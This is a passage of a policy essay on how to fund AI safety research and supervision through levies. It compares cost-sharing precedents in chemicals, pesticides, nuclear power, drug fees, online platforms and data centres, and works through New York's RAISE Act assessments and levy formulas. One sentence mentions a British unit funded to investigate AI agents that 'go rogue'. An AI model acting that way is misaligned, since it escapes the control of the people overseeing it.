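The AI Safety Fund shows that control can move to the payers without anyone planning it. At first the Meridian Institute, a separate non-profit, ran the fund, and the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* described it as independently administered. In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Forum took over. The Forum may choose projects well, but its founding members develop the models that the researchers study. A law that creates a fund should therefore specify who takes over if the administrator closes.

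The Alignment Project gives donors less say over what gets funded, because the UK institute selects the projects. OpenAI said that its gift would not influence the process, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. Yet OpenAI supplied about a fifth of the £27 million, and the institute may hesitate to fund work that could put the next gift at risk. A compulsory charge removes this worry, because a payer cannot stop paying when it dislikes the results.

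Payers can still gain influence through the people who choose projects. The Alignment Project's expert advisory board includes Yoshua Bengio and Zico Kolter, according to Republic World's *OpenAI, Microsoft Join UK-led Global Coalition To Safeguard AI Development* (2026). Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024. A statutory fund should make its board members declare such ties and stay out of decisions that affect the company, though Kolter's role does not show that the project favours OpenAI. Banning anyone who has worked for a developer would go too far, since few other people know the leading models well. Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, used to lead alignment research at OpenAI.

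Donated computing credits create a similar dependence. A researcher who uses a company's models for free may lose access after publishing an embarrassing result. The authority could require registrants to pay in cash and, separately, to give approved researchers access to their models.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a safety standards body without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. If such a body collected fees for shared research, the companies could start quickly and use their own expertise. But they would control the research agenda, and rivals that didn't join could use the published research without paying for it.

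Governments can interfere as well. AP reports that officials at CAISI were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, and that the centre has stopped publishing its research. According to Transformer, the administration stopped it from publishing assessments of models in June 2026. If a levy paid for research that stayed secret, other developers could not learn from it, and most of the reason for sharing the cost would disappear.

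A legislature could reduce both dangers by giving a board the sole power to choose projects and appointing its members for fixed terms. Payers could suggest topics and comment on priorities, and ministers could appoint some of the members, but neither group should be able to block a grant. The board would publish every result by a deadline, leaving out only details that would help an attacker.

### Earmarking or general taxation

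The law reserves the revenue from an earmarked tax for a particular purpose. Kritik Bakis' *The Case for Taxing AI* gives two examples, the US petrol tax that pays for highways and the British television fee that supports the BBC, and lists AI safety research among the possible uses of an AI tax. Earmarking is attractive because it offers a steadier income. CAISI's budget has stayed at $10 million for three years while its work has become more urgent, and an earmarked charge could have grown without a new decision in Congress each year.

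Earmarking doesn't guarantee enough money. Congress has not raised the federal petrol tax since 1993, and since 2008 it has repeatedly had to top up the highway fund from general revenue. A charge on computing capacity could instead raise too much. If capacity doubled in a year and the rate stayed the same, a $500 million research budget would become $1 billion, whether or not there were enough good projects to spend it on. More money might not solve the staffing problem. At the House hearing FedScoop covered, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said it is hard to recruit testers who could earn more in the private sector. A new fund would help with this only if the law let it pay more than ordinary government salaries.

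General taxation lets a government respond to a new danger without first finding a suitable group to charge. Britain's 2026 Budget provided £40 million for a unit to investigate incidents in which AI agents go rogue, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*. Taxpayers also have some reason to contribute, because the public benefits from safety research. But general taxation lets developers leave everyone else to pay for making their industry safer.

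Registrants should probably pay the full cost of supervision and of finding unregistered clusters, since these costs come from regulating their industry. They should probably share the cost of published research with taxpayers, since both groups benefit from it. The main risk is that the legislature cuts its own research funding once the levy brings in money, so that research gains little. To discourage this, the law could release each levy dollar for research only when the government adds a dollar of its own, although a later legislature could repeal that condition.

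## How other industries charge newcomers for shared costs

A developer that joins a shared safety budget in its fifth year benefits from four years of work that others paid for. Other industries have had to decide what such a latecomer owes. Chemical and pesticide makers pay a share of the cost of existing studies, and nuclear operators promise to pay after an accident. Drug companies and large online platforms pay yearly fees towards their own supervision. American data centres now have to pay for the grid equipment they need.

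### Chemicals: buying into an old study

Under the EU's REACH regulation, a company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a chemical a year must register it and supply safety data, or it may not sell the chemical. Companies with the same chemical register it together. A newcomer has to ask the earlier registrants for their results from tests on vertebrate animals, because REACH does not let it repeat those tests. Without further rules, the earlier registrants could charge whatever they liked for the results.

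REACH requires earlier registrants and newcomers to make every effort to agree on a "fair, transparent and non-discriminatory" division of the cost. Under a 2016 implementing regulation, the earlier registrants must itemise their spending and separate the cost of studies from administration. A newcomer pays only for the data that its own registration requires, and small producers need less data. Any agreement must also provide for refunds when more companies join. If the companies can't agree on a formula, each pays an equal share.

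Suppose four firms paid $25 million each for a $100 million study, and a fifth firm then needs it. With five firms, an equal share is $20 million. The fifth firm pays that amount, and each of the other four gets $5 million back, so all five have now paid $20 million. In general:

newcomer's payment = cost of the study ÷ (number of earlier payers + 1)

refund to each earlier payer = newcomer's payment ÷ number of earlier payers

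A sixth firm would pay $16.7 million, and the other five would get $3.3 million each.

The refund matters as much as the payment. If the newcomer's $20 million went to the authority, each of the four founders would still be out $25 million, and every company would have a reason to wait for someone else to start. With refunds, a company that waits gains only the use of its money until it joins, though that can still be valuable. At 8% interest, a $20 million payment made three years late should be $25.2 million, so a newcomer that pays an equal share without interest keeps the $5.2 million difference.

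The calculation also leaves out failed research. If the four founders had paid for two $100 million studies and only one had produced anything useful, a newcomer could buy into that one for $20 million, while each founder would have paid $45 million after the refund. This is a small problem for chemicals, since a standard toxicity test nearly always yields a usable result. It would be a large problem for AI safety research, where many projects produce nothing useful. A fairer buy-in would cover a share of the whole programme, including failures, which would be $40 million in this example.

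REACH does not set prices, and access to a joint file can cost a newcomer from a few hundred euros to well over €100,000. If negotiations fail, the newcomer can take the dispute to the European Chemicals Agency, which examines how hard each side tried to agree but does not set the price. If the agency finds for the newcomer, it lets the newcomer use the data after paying a share of the cost. The earlier registrants can sue for more in a national court. After 12 years, other companies can use a study summary for free.

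Small companies complained for years that lead registrants demanded lump sums without explaining them, and the 2016 rules came six years after the first big registration deadline. Data quality has been another weakness. In 2018 Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment reported serious gaps in about a third of the files it checked for high-volume chemicals. National inspectors and customs officers look for companies that sell without registering, and penalties vary by country.

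### Pesticides: pay first, argue later

American pesticide law handles disputes faster. A company that develops a new active ingredient gets exclusive use of its data for ten years after registration. Other companies can then rely on the data to register their own products, but they must offer to pay for it if it was submitted to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) within the past 15 years. The statute has no formula for the payment, and if the companies have not agreed within 90 days of the offer, either can demand binding arbitration. Courts can overturn the result only for fraud or misconduct.

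Arbitrators can award more than a share of costs. In a dispute that the Supreme Court described in *Thomas v. Union Carbide* (1985), they ordered PPG to pay Stauffer half of its testing costs plus a royalty on certain sales for ten years. A company must promise to pay before it knows the amount, and the possibility of a royalty makes that amount hard to predict.

EPA does not delay the newcomer's registration during arbitration, so an incumbent gains nothing by dragging out the talks. An incumbent that refuses to take part forfeits its claim, while a newcomer that refuses to take part or to pay the award loses its registration and the right to sell.

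An AI authority could copy most of this if it kept audited accounts of each research project. The final sanction would be harder to copy, because a developer can usually train and sell a model without anyone's approval. The authority would also have to charge newcomers for published research, such as testing methods, that they can already use without permission. A pesticide company, by contrast, needs EPA's permission to rely on a published study.

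### Nuclear power: a bill after the accident

Since 1975, the Price-Anderson Act has made operators of large American reactors insure one another. Each site must carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, all the operators split the excess by number of reactors:

payment per reactor = damage above $500 million ÷ number of reactors in the pool

The payment cannot exceed about $158 million per reactor for each accident, and about $25 million per reactor in any one year. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set these limits in 2023 and adjusts them for inflation every five years. A surcharge of up to 5% can be added to cover legal costs. With about 95 reactors, the pool could raise roughly $15 billion. A $2 billion accident would lead to a bill of $15.8 million per reactor.

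A new operator joins the pool when its reactor is licensed to run, on the same terms as everyone else. It pays no buy-in and owes nothing for earlier accidents. Reactors below 100 megawatts stay out of the pool, but Congress decided in 2005 that several small reactors on one site can count as one. Each operator must prove that it could pay one year's instalment, for instance with a bond, a letter of credit or its cash flow. If it doesn't keep up this proof, the NRC can act against its licence.

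No accident has ever drawn on the shared layer. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 cost the private insurers about $71 million, far below the point at which other operators would have had to contribute. A worse accident might also close reactors across the country, so operators would lose income at the same time as they had to contribute. The Act limits the industry's total liability, and Congress would have to decide who paid for any damage beyond the limit. Critics reasonably call this limit a public subsidy.

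In principle, the pool works because it has many members. A $1 billion cost split among 95 reactors comes to about $10.5 million each. Split among five AI developers, it would come to $200 million each, or $250 million if the accident bankrupted the developer that caused it and left the other four to pay. A pool that small offers little protection against a very large accident, though requiring each developer to post a bond or carry insurance could still help the victims.

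### Nuclear power: reviews by other operators

Utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) nine months after Three Mile Island because they feared that another accident at any plant would turn the public against all of them. About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes engineers from other companies. The team grades the plant, and INPO's president presents the grades to the chief executives in a closed meeting. Members fund INPO through dues that they set themselves, with no statutory formula. Its budget was around $100 million in 2010. A new operator starts paying dues when it joins and gets a continuing service in return, so there is little past work for it to help pay for.

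INPO membership is voluntary in principle, but a utility would find it very hard to leave, because if it stopped paying its dues it would have trouble with its insurer and then with its regulator. The NRC requires each operator to carry at least $1.06 billion of insurance for stabilising and cleaning up its own site after an accident. Most of that insurance comes from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual company that the utilities own, which expects its customers to belong to INPO and considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums. The NRC also recognises INPO's accreditation of training programmes.

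Peer pressure alone was not always enough. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. The NRC shut it down in 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty, and top executives left only after INPO complained to the utility's board. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. Both INPO's reviewers and the NRC had missed it. INPO also keeps its grades secret, which probably makes plant staff more candid but leaves the public unable to judge the reviewers.

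The AI industry is small enough for a body that reviews its members, and several leading developers already belong to the Frontier Model Forum. But no developer needs the Forum's approval to get insurance, and no regulator relies on its findings, so a developer could leave after a bad review and lose only some goodwill.

### Drug fees: paying for a faster answer

In the early 1990s, American drug companies often waited more than two years for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to decide on a new drug. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge them fees to hire more reviewers, and in return the FDA accepted deadlines for its decisions. Congress renews the arrangement every five years, and the current term runs until September 2027.

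The law sets a revenue target for each year. Application fees must raise 20% of it, and yearly fees on approved products raise the rest. The FDA sets each fee by dividing its share of the target by the expected number of applications or products. In the 2026 fiscal year, the agency charged about $4.7 million for an application with clinical data and about $442,000 for each approved product. A company with fewer than 500 employees can usually file its first application without paying, and it owes no yearly fee until it has an approved product. Evasion is a minor problem because the FDA does not accept applications from companies that owe fees.

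The fees sped up drug approvals, as intended. In 2002 Congress's audit office reported that the median approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. The review staff grew by more than half over the same period. Fees now pay for about two-thirds of the agency's drug review work.

The evidence on regulatory capture is mixed. Carpenter and colleagues, in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008, found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were several times as likely to be withdrawn later for safety reasons as drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the data, and the researchers corrected some errors but said the pattern held. Philipson and colleagues estimated in the same year that faster access had saved patients 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, against at most 56,000 lost to unsafe drugs. Both findings could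 be right, because faster approval may be worth having on average even if a rush before the deadline leads to some bad decisions. The rush comes from the deadlines rather than the fees themselves.

The industry also influences the agency more subtly, by negotiating its performance goals at each renewal. Because the agency needs the next renewal to pay its staff, it has a reason to accept goals that the companies like. Until 2002, for example, the agency could not spend fee money on monitoring drugs already on the market, though that spending might have benefited patients most.

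The FDA may collect the fees only if Congress keeps its own funding for drug reviews above a minimum that rises with inflation, so the fees can't simply replace public money. The same safeguard would suit a shared safety budget.

This bargain would be harder to repeat with AI developers. Drug companies accepted the fees because they were losing sales while they waited for permission. A developer that only has to register does not wait for a decision, so it would gain little from a faster office. The office would also be at less risk of capture, because it would have no approvals to hurry.

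### Large online platforms: a fee limited by profits

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the European Commission supervises online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. It recovers the cost from them. The Commission estimated this cost at about €45 million for 2024 and €58 million for 2025, and it divides the total by number of users:

fee = total cost × the service's share of all users of the supervised services

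No company has to pay more than 0.05% of its worldwide profit for the previous year, and the others make up the shortfall. Suppose the total is €58 million and a platform has 10% of the users, so its share is €5.8 million. If it made a profit of €4 billion, it pays only €2 million, and its rivals pay the remaining €3.8 million. A company that lost money pays nothing. Amazon reported a loss for 2022 and so owed nothing in the first round. Meta complained that loss-making companies paid nothing however much supervision they needed.

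The complaint would be stronger in AI, because a leading developer can spend billions on a cluster and lose money for years. A limit based on profit could therefore exempt some of the companies that most need watching.

A newly designated platform pays a share of the yearly costs but nothing towards setting up the system. New York's assessment on AI developers treats newcomers the same way. Platforms must publish their user numbers every six months, and if the Commission doubts the figures, it can designate a platform using other information. It can fine a company up to 1% of its yearly turnover for giving false information in response to a request.

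Meta and TikTok both challenged their first bills. In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the fee decisions because the Commission had set out its method for counting users in the wrong kind of legal act. The Commission had put the method in the decisions addressed to each company, but the Act required a delegated act, a kind of regulation that the European Parliament and the member states can block. The court kept the fees in force for up to 12 months so that the Commission could adopt the method properly.

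An AI levy based on capacity would be open to the same attack. The method for converting different chips into H100-equivalents can change a bill by more than the choice of rate, so a legislature should make sure the method is in the law or a formal regulation before the first invoice goes out.

### Data centres: the grid-cost law of December 2026

American data centres are the newest example. AP's *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects* reports that on 3 December 2026 President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which speeds up permits for energy projects and is meant to stop new AI data centres from raising other customers' electricity bills. Altcoinlog's *Trump signs law making crypto miners pay for grid expansion* (2026) quotes the final text as requiring owners and operators to pay the full cost of the infrastructure built for them "regardless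 of whether they take the electric service that they request."

The December law turns a voluntary pledge into a binding rule. In March 2026, seven large technology companies accepted a White House pledge to pay for their own power plants and grid upgrades. Mondaq's *The New Political Economy Of Data Center Power* notes that the pledge had no penalties or means of enforcement. By July it covered 187 utilities, cooperatives and developers, along with 23 governors, according to POWER's *White House Expands Data Center Ratepayer Pledge*. The House's Ratepayer Protection Act, which stalled in the Senate, would have required state regulators only to consider a similar rule.

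#### What a data centre owes

The law has a retail part and a transmission part. Under the retail part, a utility may not pass on to other customers any of the extra cost of serving a data centre. PJ Media's *Trump Signed the Permitting Law* (2026), an opinion column, describes that cost as whatever the utility would have avoided spending if it had never agreed to serve the site. This includes new generation and storage as well as wires.

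Suppose the company with 150,000 H100s wants 200 megawatts, and the utility spends $300 million on a power line and a substation. The utility would have spent $40 million of this anyway to replace worn-out equipment. The company owes the other $260 million, or $13 million a year over 20 years, ignoring interest. If it closes the site after four years, it has paid $52 million and still owes $208 million.

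The company also has to provide security before the utility builds. National Law Review's *BAAJA Permitting Reform* (2026) describes this security as financial assurances or contributions, and adds that the utility can continue to recover its costs if the customer leaves early. Without security, the utility would be unlikely to collect $208 million from a company that failed.

The transmission part applies to the high-voltage lines that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates. FERC has until 3 March 2027 to revise its pricing policy and propose a rule, and then a year to finish the rule. Data centres would pay a share of the existing system plus a "reasonable assessment" of the extra cost they cause. Utilities would subtract the extra payments from what they collect from everyone else, so nobody pays twice for the same line. A data centre that agreed to have its supply interrupted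 at busy times would pay less.

States can go further by requiring data centres to supply their own generation, awarding connections to the projects that offer other customers the most, or charging data centres more than they cost to serve and using the surplus to cut other customers' bills. Charging more than the cost of service turns a cost-based fee into something closer to a tax.

#### Old sites, small sites and sites off the grid

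*Would federal BAAJA permitting reforms require data center developers to pay* (Pearce, 2026), a fact check published before the final vote, described the bill as covering new and existing data centres. According to National Law Review, the retail protections in the signed law apply only to sites that connect on or after 3 December 2026. Arrangements that a state approved earlier stay in force unless the state revises them. Companies that built early therefore keep an advantage over newcomers. This is the reverse of the free-riding that a shared safety budget is supposed to prevent. Existing sites may still pay more for transmission once FERC's rule is final.

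A developer might try to stay below a threshold by building several small sites. The September 2026 draft set the threshold for the retail rules at 20 megawatts. It combined sites under common ownership and counted phased projects at their expected final size, as Legal 500's *BAAJA Blast Part 3* (2026) explains. That is a better aggregation rule than most AI proposals have. The transmission part of the signed law has no threshold, and FERC has to decide which customers it covers, according to Coin Insider's *U.S. Enacts Law Requiring New Transmission Pricing Rules for Crypto Miners* (2026). An off-grid site with its own generators would escape, though it also causes the grid no cost. Computers that support a factory's main business are exempt too, as Libnanews' *Trump signe la réforme énergétique* notes.

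The hardest disputes will probably concern shared equipment. If the example company's new line has room for another 100 megawatts, a second data centre can connect a year later at almost no extra cost. Under the avoided-cost test, the second company would then owe almost nothing beyond its ordinary share of the existing grid, even though its rival paid for the line. Under a buy-in by capacity, it would owe a third of the $260 million, or about $87 million, which would be refunded to the first company. Some utilities already give such refunds when they extend a line for one customer and others join later. Coin Insider reports that FERC may also put data centres into a class of their own and allocate costs to them collectively, which could have a similar effect.

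The test can also produce the opposite result. If the grid had room for the first data centre but not the second, the second would have to pay for the entire upgrade, even though both contributed to the shortage.

#### How much money, and how good the evidence is

Senator Martin Heinrich, who co-wrote the law, expects data centres to pay about $55 billion towards transmission over ten years, about $35 billion more than under earlier policy. *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026) traces the estimate to the consultancy Grid Strategies. It is an advocate's figure, and FERC has not yet written the rule it depends on. Even so, the extra $35 billion would average $3.5 billion a year, seven times the hypothetical $500 million safety budget.

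There is less agreement on how much data centres raise other people's bills. E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), a consultancy report, treats growing demand as only one of many causes. It cites a Georgia Tech working paper that found a small average increase in some US counties after their first data centre arrived. Oregon passed a similar law in 2025 for sites above 20 megawatts. Tom's Hardware's *House passes act to make AI data centers pay for grid upgrades* credits that law with a 30% rise in data centres' electricity bills and a 1.3% fall in residential costs. This suggests such rules can shift costs onto data centres, though about a year of results from one state is weak evidence.

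Congress acted anyway, because the cost of a particular substation is easy to see and voters were angry about their bills. The industry's main trade group had not endorsed the bill in November, according to The Standard's *US Congress gets first post-'Blue Wave' crack at data centers*. But the same law also benefits data centre developers by shortening environmental reviews and making projects harder to block in court. Aaron Weiss of the Center for Western Priorities, a conservation group, said the new law makes the main environmental review law "toothless", according to Utah Public Radio's *Trump signs “BAAJA” bill featuring sweeping federal reforms* (2026). Drug companies similarly accepted fees in exchange for faster decisions, but a safety levy on its own would offer developers no benefit as tangible as these.

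Avoided cost would work well for charging AI developers for supervision, because particular companies cause most of that cost. It would not work for published safety research, because a sixth developer adds nothing to the cost of a study that five others have already funded, so it would be charged nothing, however much it benefited. Charging for research requires a buy-in or a yearly division of the cost among everyone who benefits.

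The rule on security and early exit would be easier to adopt. A shared programme that signs five-year research contracts, like a utility that builds a substation, could lose a payer before the costs are covered. A company with a $15 million yearly share could post a bond for its remaining payments, starting at $75 million, and get part of it back with each payment.

### Which features would carry over to AI

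| Feature | Where it works now | What it depends on | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers buy into old studies, and earlier payers get refunds | chemicals, pesticides | measurable shared costs, and control over who may use the data | research costs are measurable, but anyone can use published results |
| Companies that don't pay lose the right to operate or sell | pesticides, drugs, nuclear power | a licence or registration to withhold | mostly lacking; New York makes payment a condition of operating a frontier model there |
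| All operators pay after one has an accident | nuclear power | many solvent payers | lacking, with only five to ten leading developers |
| Industry reviewers grade each site | nuclear power | few sites, and insurers and a regulator that act on the results | few developers, but no insurer or regulator to back the reviews |
| Companies pay a fee for faster decisions | drugs | an approval that companies are waiting for | lacking under registration, possible under licensing |
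| A yearly fee with a limit based on profit | online platforms | profitable companies and an agreed measure of size | capacity is measurable, but some large developers make losses |
| Each customer pays the extra costs that it causes | electricity grid | costs that officials can trace to one customer | present for supervision, lacking for published research |
| Security up front and liability after exit | electricity grid | a supplier that can refuse to build or connect | possible if chip sales or grid connections depend on it |

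## Setting the charge and dividing it among payers

Once an authority knows how much money it needs, it has to choose a levy base, the quantity on which it calculates each company's charge. This choice can affect a company's charge more than the size of the budget does. In an example below, one newcomer pays $200,000 a year toward a $500 million budget under one base and $100 million a year under another.

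### Six levy bases

| Levy base | Measuring it | Avoiding it | Burden on small firms | Effect on the decision to build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat entry fee | very easy | rent from a company that has already paid | heavy | deters some entrants, but not expansion |
| Installed capacity | fairly easy, by counting chips | hard, short of hiding chips or moving them abroad | proportional to size | adds slightly to the cost of every chip |
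| Computation used | hard without meters | under-report use of one's own machines | proportional to use | small, since idle chips cost nothing |
| Development spending | moderate, from company accounts | classify spending as something else | falls on start-ups before they have sales | adds slightly to the cost of every project |
| Revenue | easy for a whole group, harder for AI alone | bundle AI with other products | light | almost none for a company without sales |
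| Assessed risk | very hard | avoid looking for dangerous capabilities | depends on the model | could favour safer projects |

A flat fee would burden small clusters proportionally more than large ones. A $10 million fee would add 0.2% to the cost of a $5.0 billion site but more than 4% to the cost of 7,900 H100s, the smallest cluster that could complete 10²⁶ operations in a year.

Basing the charge on installed capacity suits a cluster register, which already records that figure. But the charge would fall on the owner, who may have leased every chip to a developer for five years at a fixed price. Unless the law let the owner pass the charge on, the owner would have to absorb it until the lease ended.

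A charge on computation would follow actual use more closely. If 2.5 million H100-equivalents ran all year at 40% of peak, they would complete about 3.2 × 10²⁸ operations. A $500 million budget would then cost about $1.6 million for each run of 10²⁶ operations, or 1.1% of the $140 million it costs to rent the chips. But the authority would depend on developers' own logs until chips contain meters. Irwin and colleagues also note that a company halves its tax if it halves the operations needed to produce the same text, even though the text is worth as much as before. This is a serious flaw for them because they want to tax the value of the work that AI replaces. It matters less for a safety budget, but a developer that made its model more efficient would still pay less even if the model were no safer.

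If the charge is based on development spending, a company can lower it by classifying less of its spending as development. An authority could compare the company's figure with any claim it makes for research tax credits, which reward reporting more. Safety research would also be charged at the same rate as other development, and exempting it would encourage companies to label other work as safety research.

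A group's revenue stays easy to audit only if the law counts all of it. If only AI revenue counts, a software company can add an AI assistant to its office programs and attribute most of the subscription price to the rest of the package.

Risk is in principle the most attractive basis for the charge, because a developer could lower its bill by becoming safer. American deposit insurance roughly does this by charging higher premiums to banks that look more likely to fail. But its administrators have decades of data on bank failures, and AI regulators have nothing similar. Developers would contest their risk scores, and a company that expected a higher bill for a dangerous capability would have less reason to test for it.

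Capacity therefore seems the best base for a charge on cluster owners. It would not work for New York, which registers developers and doesn't ask about their chips.

### New York's pro rata share

New York appears to be the only place that has enacted a charge on AI developers for the cost of supervising them. In the text published by the New York State Senate, one sentence of the RAISE Act has the Department of Financial Services assess large developers "in pro rata shares" for the cost of administering the Act, including all direct and indirect costs. The Act gives no formula, so the department has to decide what the shares should be proportional to. It could use revenue, the number of frontier models or the staff time spent on each company, or it could give every developer an equal share.

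The Act lets the new AI office, DIGIT, adopt regulations. DIGIT should probably set the formula for the charge in a regulation before sending any bills, to avoid a challenge like the one to the EU's platform fees.

The department already charges other industries in several ways. Under the state law reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, insurers pay in proportion to the premiums they collect in New York, while banking businesses pay the costs that come solely from regulating them. The closest precedent may be the department's charge on virtual currency companies, which also needed a new kind of supervision. According to Mondaq's *What New York Virtual Currency Licensees Should Know*, each of these companies pays a "supervisory component" and a "regulatory component":

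company's bill = its supervisory component + (total cost − all supervisory components) ÷ number of companies

The supervisory component depends on the value of a company's transactions and of the assets it holds for customers. The department sorts companies into small, medium and large using measures like these, because it expects larger ones to need more of its time. All companies share the remaining cost equally.

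Suppose DIGIT spent $10 million a year on the Act and supervised five developers. It might set the supervisory component at $2 million for each of two large companies, $1 million for a medium one and $500,000 for each of two small ones. That would cover $6 million, and splitting the remaining $4 million equally would add $800,000 to each company's charge. Each large company would pay $2.8 million, the medium one $1.8 million and each small one $1.3 million, compared with $2 million each under an equal split of the whole cost. Small developers would get some relief, but a company a hundredth the size of its largest rival could still pay nearly half as much.

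The billing rules for virtual currency companies also show how the department might treat newcomers. New York Codes, Rules and Regulations' *Billing and Assessment Process* provides for five bills in each fiscal year, starting on 1 April. Four quarterly bills each cover about a quarter of the expected cost, and a final bill corrects for the actual cost. A company that holds a licence for any part of a quarter pays for the whole quarter. If the department used the same system for AI, a developer that registered on 20 March 2027 would pay for January to March but not for earlier quarters.

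#### What the bill might include

The $10 million figure is invented. The Act sets no budget or upper limit, and National Law Review's compliance guide tells developers to plan for assessments but gives no amount. At an assumed $200,000 a person, including rent and equipment, $10 million would pay for 50 staff. In September the office had just hired its first full-time employee, a deputy director (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The first bills could therefore be small, unless the department also recovers the cost of setting up the office and its portal.

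Developers will probably argue about shared costs. Kaitlin Asrow, the department's acting superintendent, told legislators in February that the planned office would be responsible for digital safety and technological governance in general (Asrow (2026), in *Joint Legislative Public Hearing on FY 2027 Executive Budget*). The Act allows the department to charge AI developers only for administering the Act. If half of the deputy director's time went to children's safety on social media, developers could reasonably refuse to pay for that half. It is similarly unclear whether developers can be charged for the Attorney General's new AI enforcement unit, since it belongs to a different agency.

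The state's testing centre at Binghamton is funded for now by $30 million from donors led by Tom Secunda, a co-founder of Bloomberg, and $25 million from the state university system, according to EIN Presswire's *Independent AI Research Center Coming to SUNY Binghamton*. If DIGIT later paid the centre to review developers' safety frameworks, it could plausibly add that cost to the assessment. This would be the easiest way for New York to make developers pay for some independent evaluation without a new law.

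The Act also makes large developers pay for some of the work that smaller ones cause. Every company that trains a frontier model must report critical safety incidents, whatever its revenue, and the office must review those reports. Only developers whose corporate group has more than $500 million in revenue share the cost. This subsidy will cost little as long as few small companies train such models, and it means a young company won't be billed just after an accident.

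### Dividing $500 million

A shared safety budget would involve much larger sums. Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI chips had the capacity of about 15 million H100s in late 2025. The stock has grown since, so the table also shows the bills if it doubled or tripled in the following year. The bills are for a site with 151,000 H100-equivalents, the size of Meta's at Eagle Mountain, and an assumed cost of $5.0 billion.

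| Capacity sharing a $500 million budget | Yearly charge per H100-equivalent | Yearly bill for the site | Share of the site's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 million (world stock, if it tripled) | $11 | $1.7m | 0.03% |
| 30 million (world stock, if it doubled) | $17 | $2.5m | 0.05% |
| 15 million (world stock, late 2025) | $33 | $5.0m | 0.1% |
| 2.5 million (registered clusters only) | $200 | $30.2m | 0.6% |

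The last row is the most realistic, because no authority can bill the whole world. A national register would leave out clusters abroad, sites below the threshold and owners who hadn't filed. Each gap raises the rate for the companies that do register, so they have good reason to want a complete register.

The site's cost is paid once, while the charge is paid every year, so rent is a fairer comparison. At $2 an hour, an H100 rents for $17,520 over a year of continuous use. An annual charge of $200 is 2.3 cents an hour, or 1.1% of the rent.

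The budget should be fixed, and the rate should be calculated by dividing the budget by registered capacity. If registered capacity doubled to 5 million, the rate would fall to $100 and the fund would still receive $500 million.

The next table divides the same budget among five invented companies, which together own the 2.5 million registered H100-equivalents. The newcomer has just built the $5.0 billion site.

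| Payer | H100-equivalents | Yearly revenue | Equal split | By capacity | By revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest technology group | 1,200,000 | $300bn | $100m | $240m | $300m |
| Second technology group | 800,000 | $150bn | $100m | $160m | $150m |
| AI developer | 249,000 | $40bn | $100m | $49.8m | $40m |
| Cloud provider | 100,000 | $9.8bn | $100m | $20m | $9.8m |
| Newcomer | 151,000 | $0.2bn | $100m | $30.2m | $0.2m |

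An equal split would take half of the newcomer's revenue. Splitting the total equally is tolerable for New York's office, where the total is small, but not for a research fund of this size. A split in proportion to revenue would charge the newcomer almost nothing, even though it owns more chips than the cloud provider.

The revenue column also depends on what counts as revenue, so lobbyists would have good reason to care about the definition. The two technology groups might earn only a tenth of their revenue from AI and the rest from advertising and shopping, while the other three earn all of theirs from AI. If the law counted only AI revenue, the AI developer's bill would rise from $40 million to $211 million, and the largest group's would fall from $300 million to $158 million.

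### Charging for old clusters and new ones

Suppose the four older companies had paid $500 million a year into the fund for three years before the newcomer built its site. The authority could charge only for new capacity, charge everyone every year, or also make the newcomer pay toward past work.

If the fund charged only for new capacity, the older companies would owe nothing for the 2 million H100-equivalents they already had. Suppose companies add 500,000 H100-equivalents in a year, including the newcomer's 151,000. To raise $500 million, the fund would have to charge $1,000 for each one added, and the newcomer would owe $151 million at once. The fund's income would also be unreliable, because it would get nothing in a year when nobody built.

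Under a yearly charge on all capacity, the newcomer would pay $30.2 million a year, which would also total $151 million after five years if nothing else changed. But it would have had time to earn the money, and its rivals would have paid for their old clusters at the same rate.

Existing owners can reasonably object that they built before the charge existed and might have planned differently, so a year or two of notice would be fair. However, a charge on an existing cluster does less economic harm than the same charge on new construction, because it cannot discourage building that has already happened. The main danger is that investors will expect the rate to keep rising.

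A buy-in would add a share of the $1.5 billion that the older companies had already spent. Based on capacity, the newcomer would owe 6.04%, or $90.6 million, bringing its first-year bill to $120.8 million. If the fund passed the buy-in to the earlier payers, the largest group would get back $46 million. Some of the early research would be out of date by then, so the authority could count the latest year's spending in full, the year before at two-thirds and the first year at one-third. This would reduce the buy-in to $60.4 million.

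A yearly charge without a buy-in is probably best for a new fund, which has little past work to charge newcomers for. The case for a buy-in gets stronger as the fund ages, especially if companies appear to be delaying registration to avoid the early payments.

#### Do charges protect incumbents?

A charge protects incumbents if newcomers pay more relative to their size. Splitting the total equally among payers does this, and so does charging only for new capacity. A yearly charge on all capacity applies the same rate to each H100-equivalent, regardless of who owns it or when they bought it.

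Even an equal rate could keep out a barely viable newcomer, but $200 is small compared with the other advantages of established companies. If a large group borrowed at 5% and the newcomer at 10%, the newcomer would pay $250 million a year more in interest on a $5.0 billion site, about eight times the charge. The choice of base matters a lot for a smaller entrant. A company with 20,000 H100s, worth $600 million at $30,000 each, would owe about $4 million a year if charged by capacity. If it joined the five companies in the table and all six split the bill equally, it would owe $83 million.

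These calculations use assumed prices, and we won't be able to check them against New York's first bills, because companies with less than $500 million in revenue don't pay.

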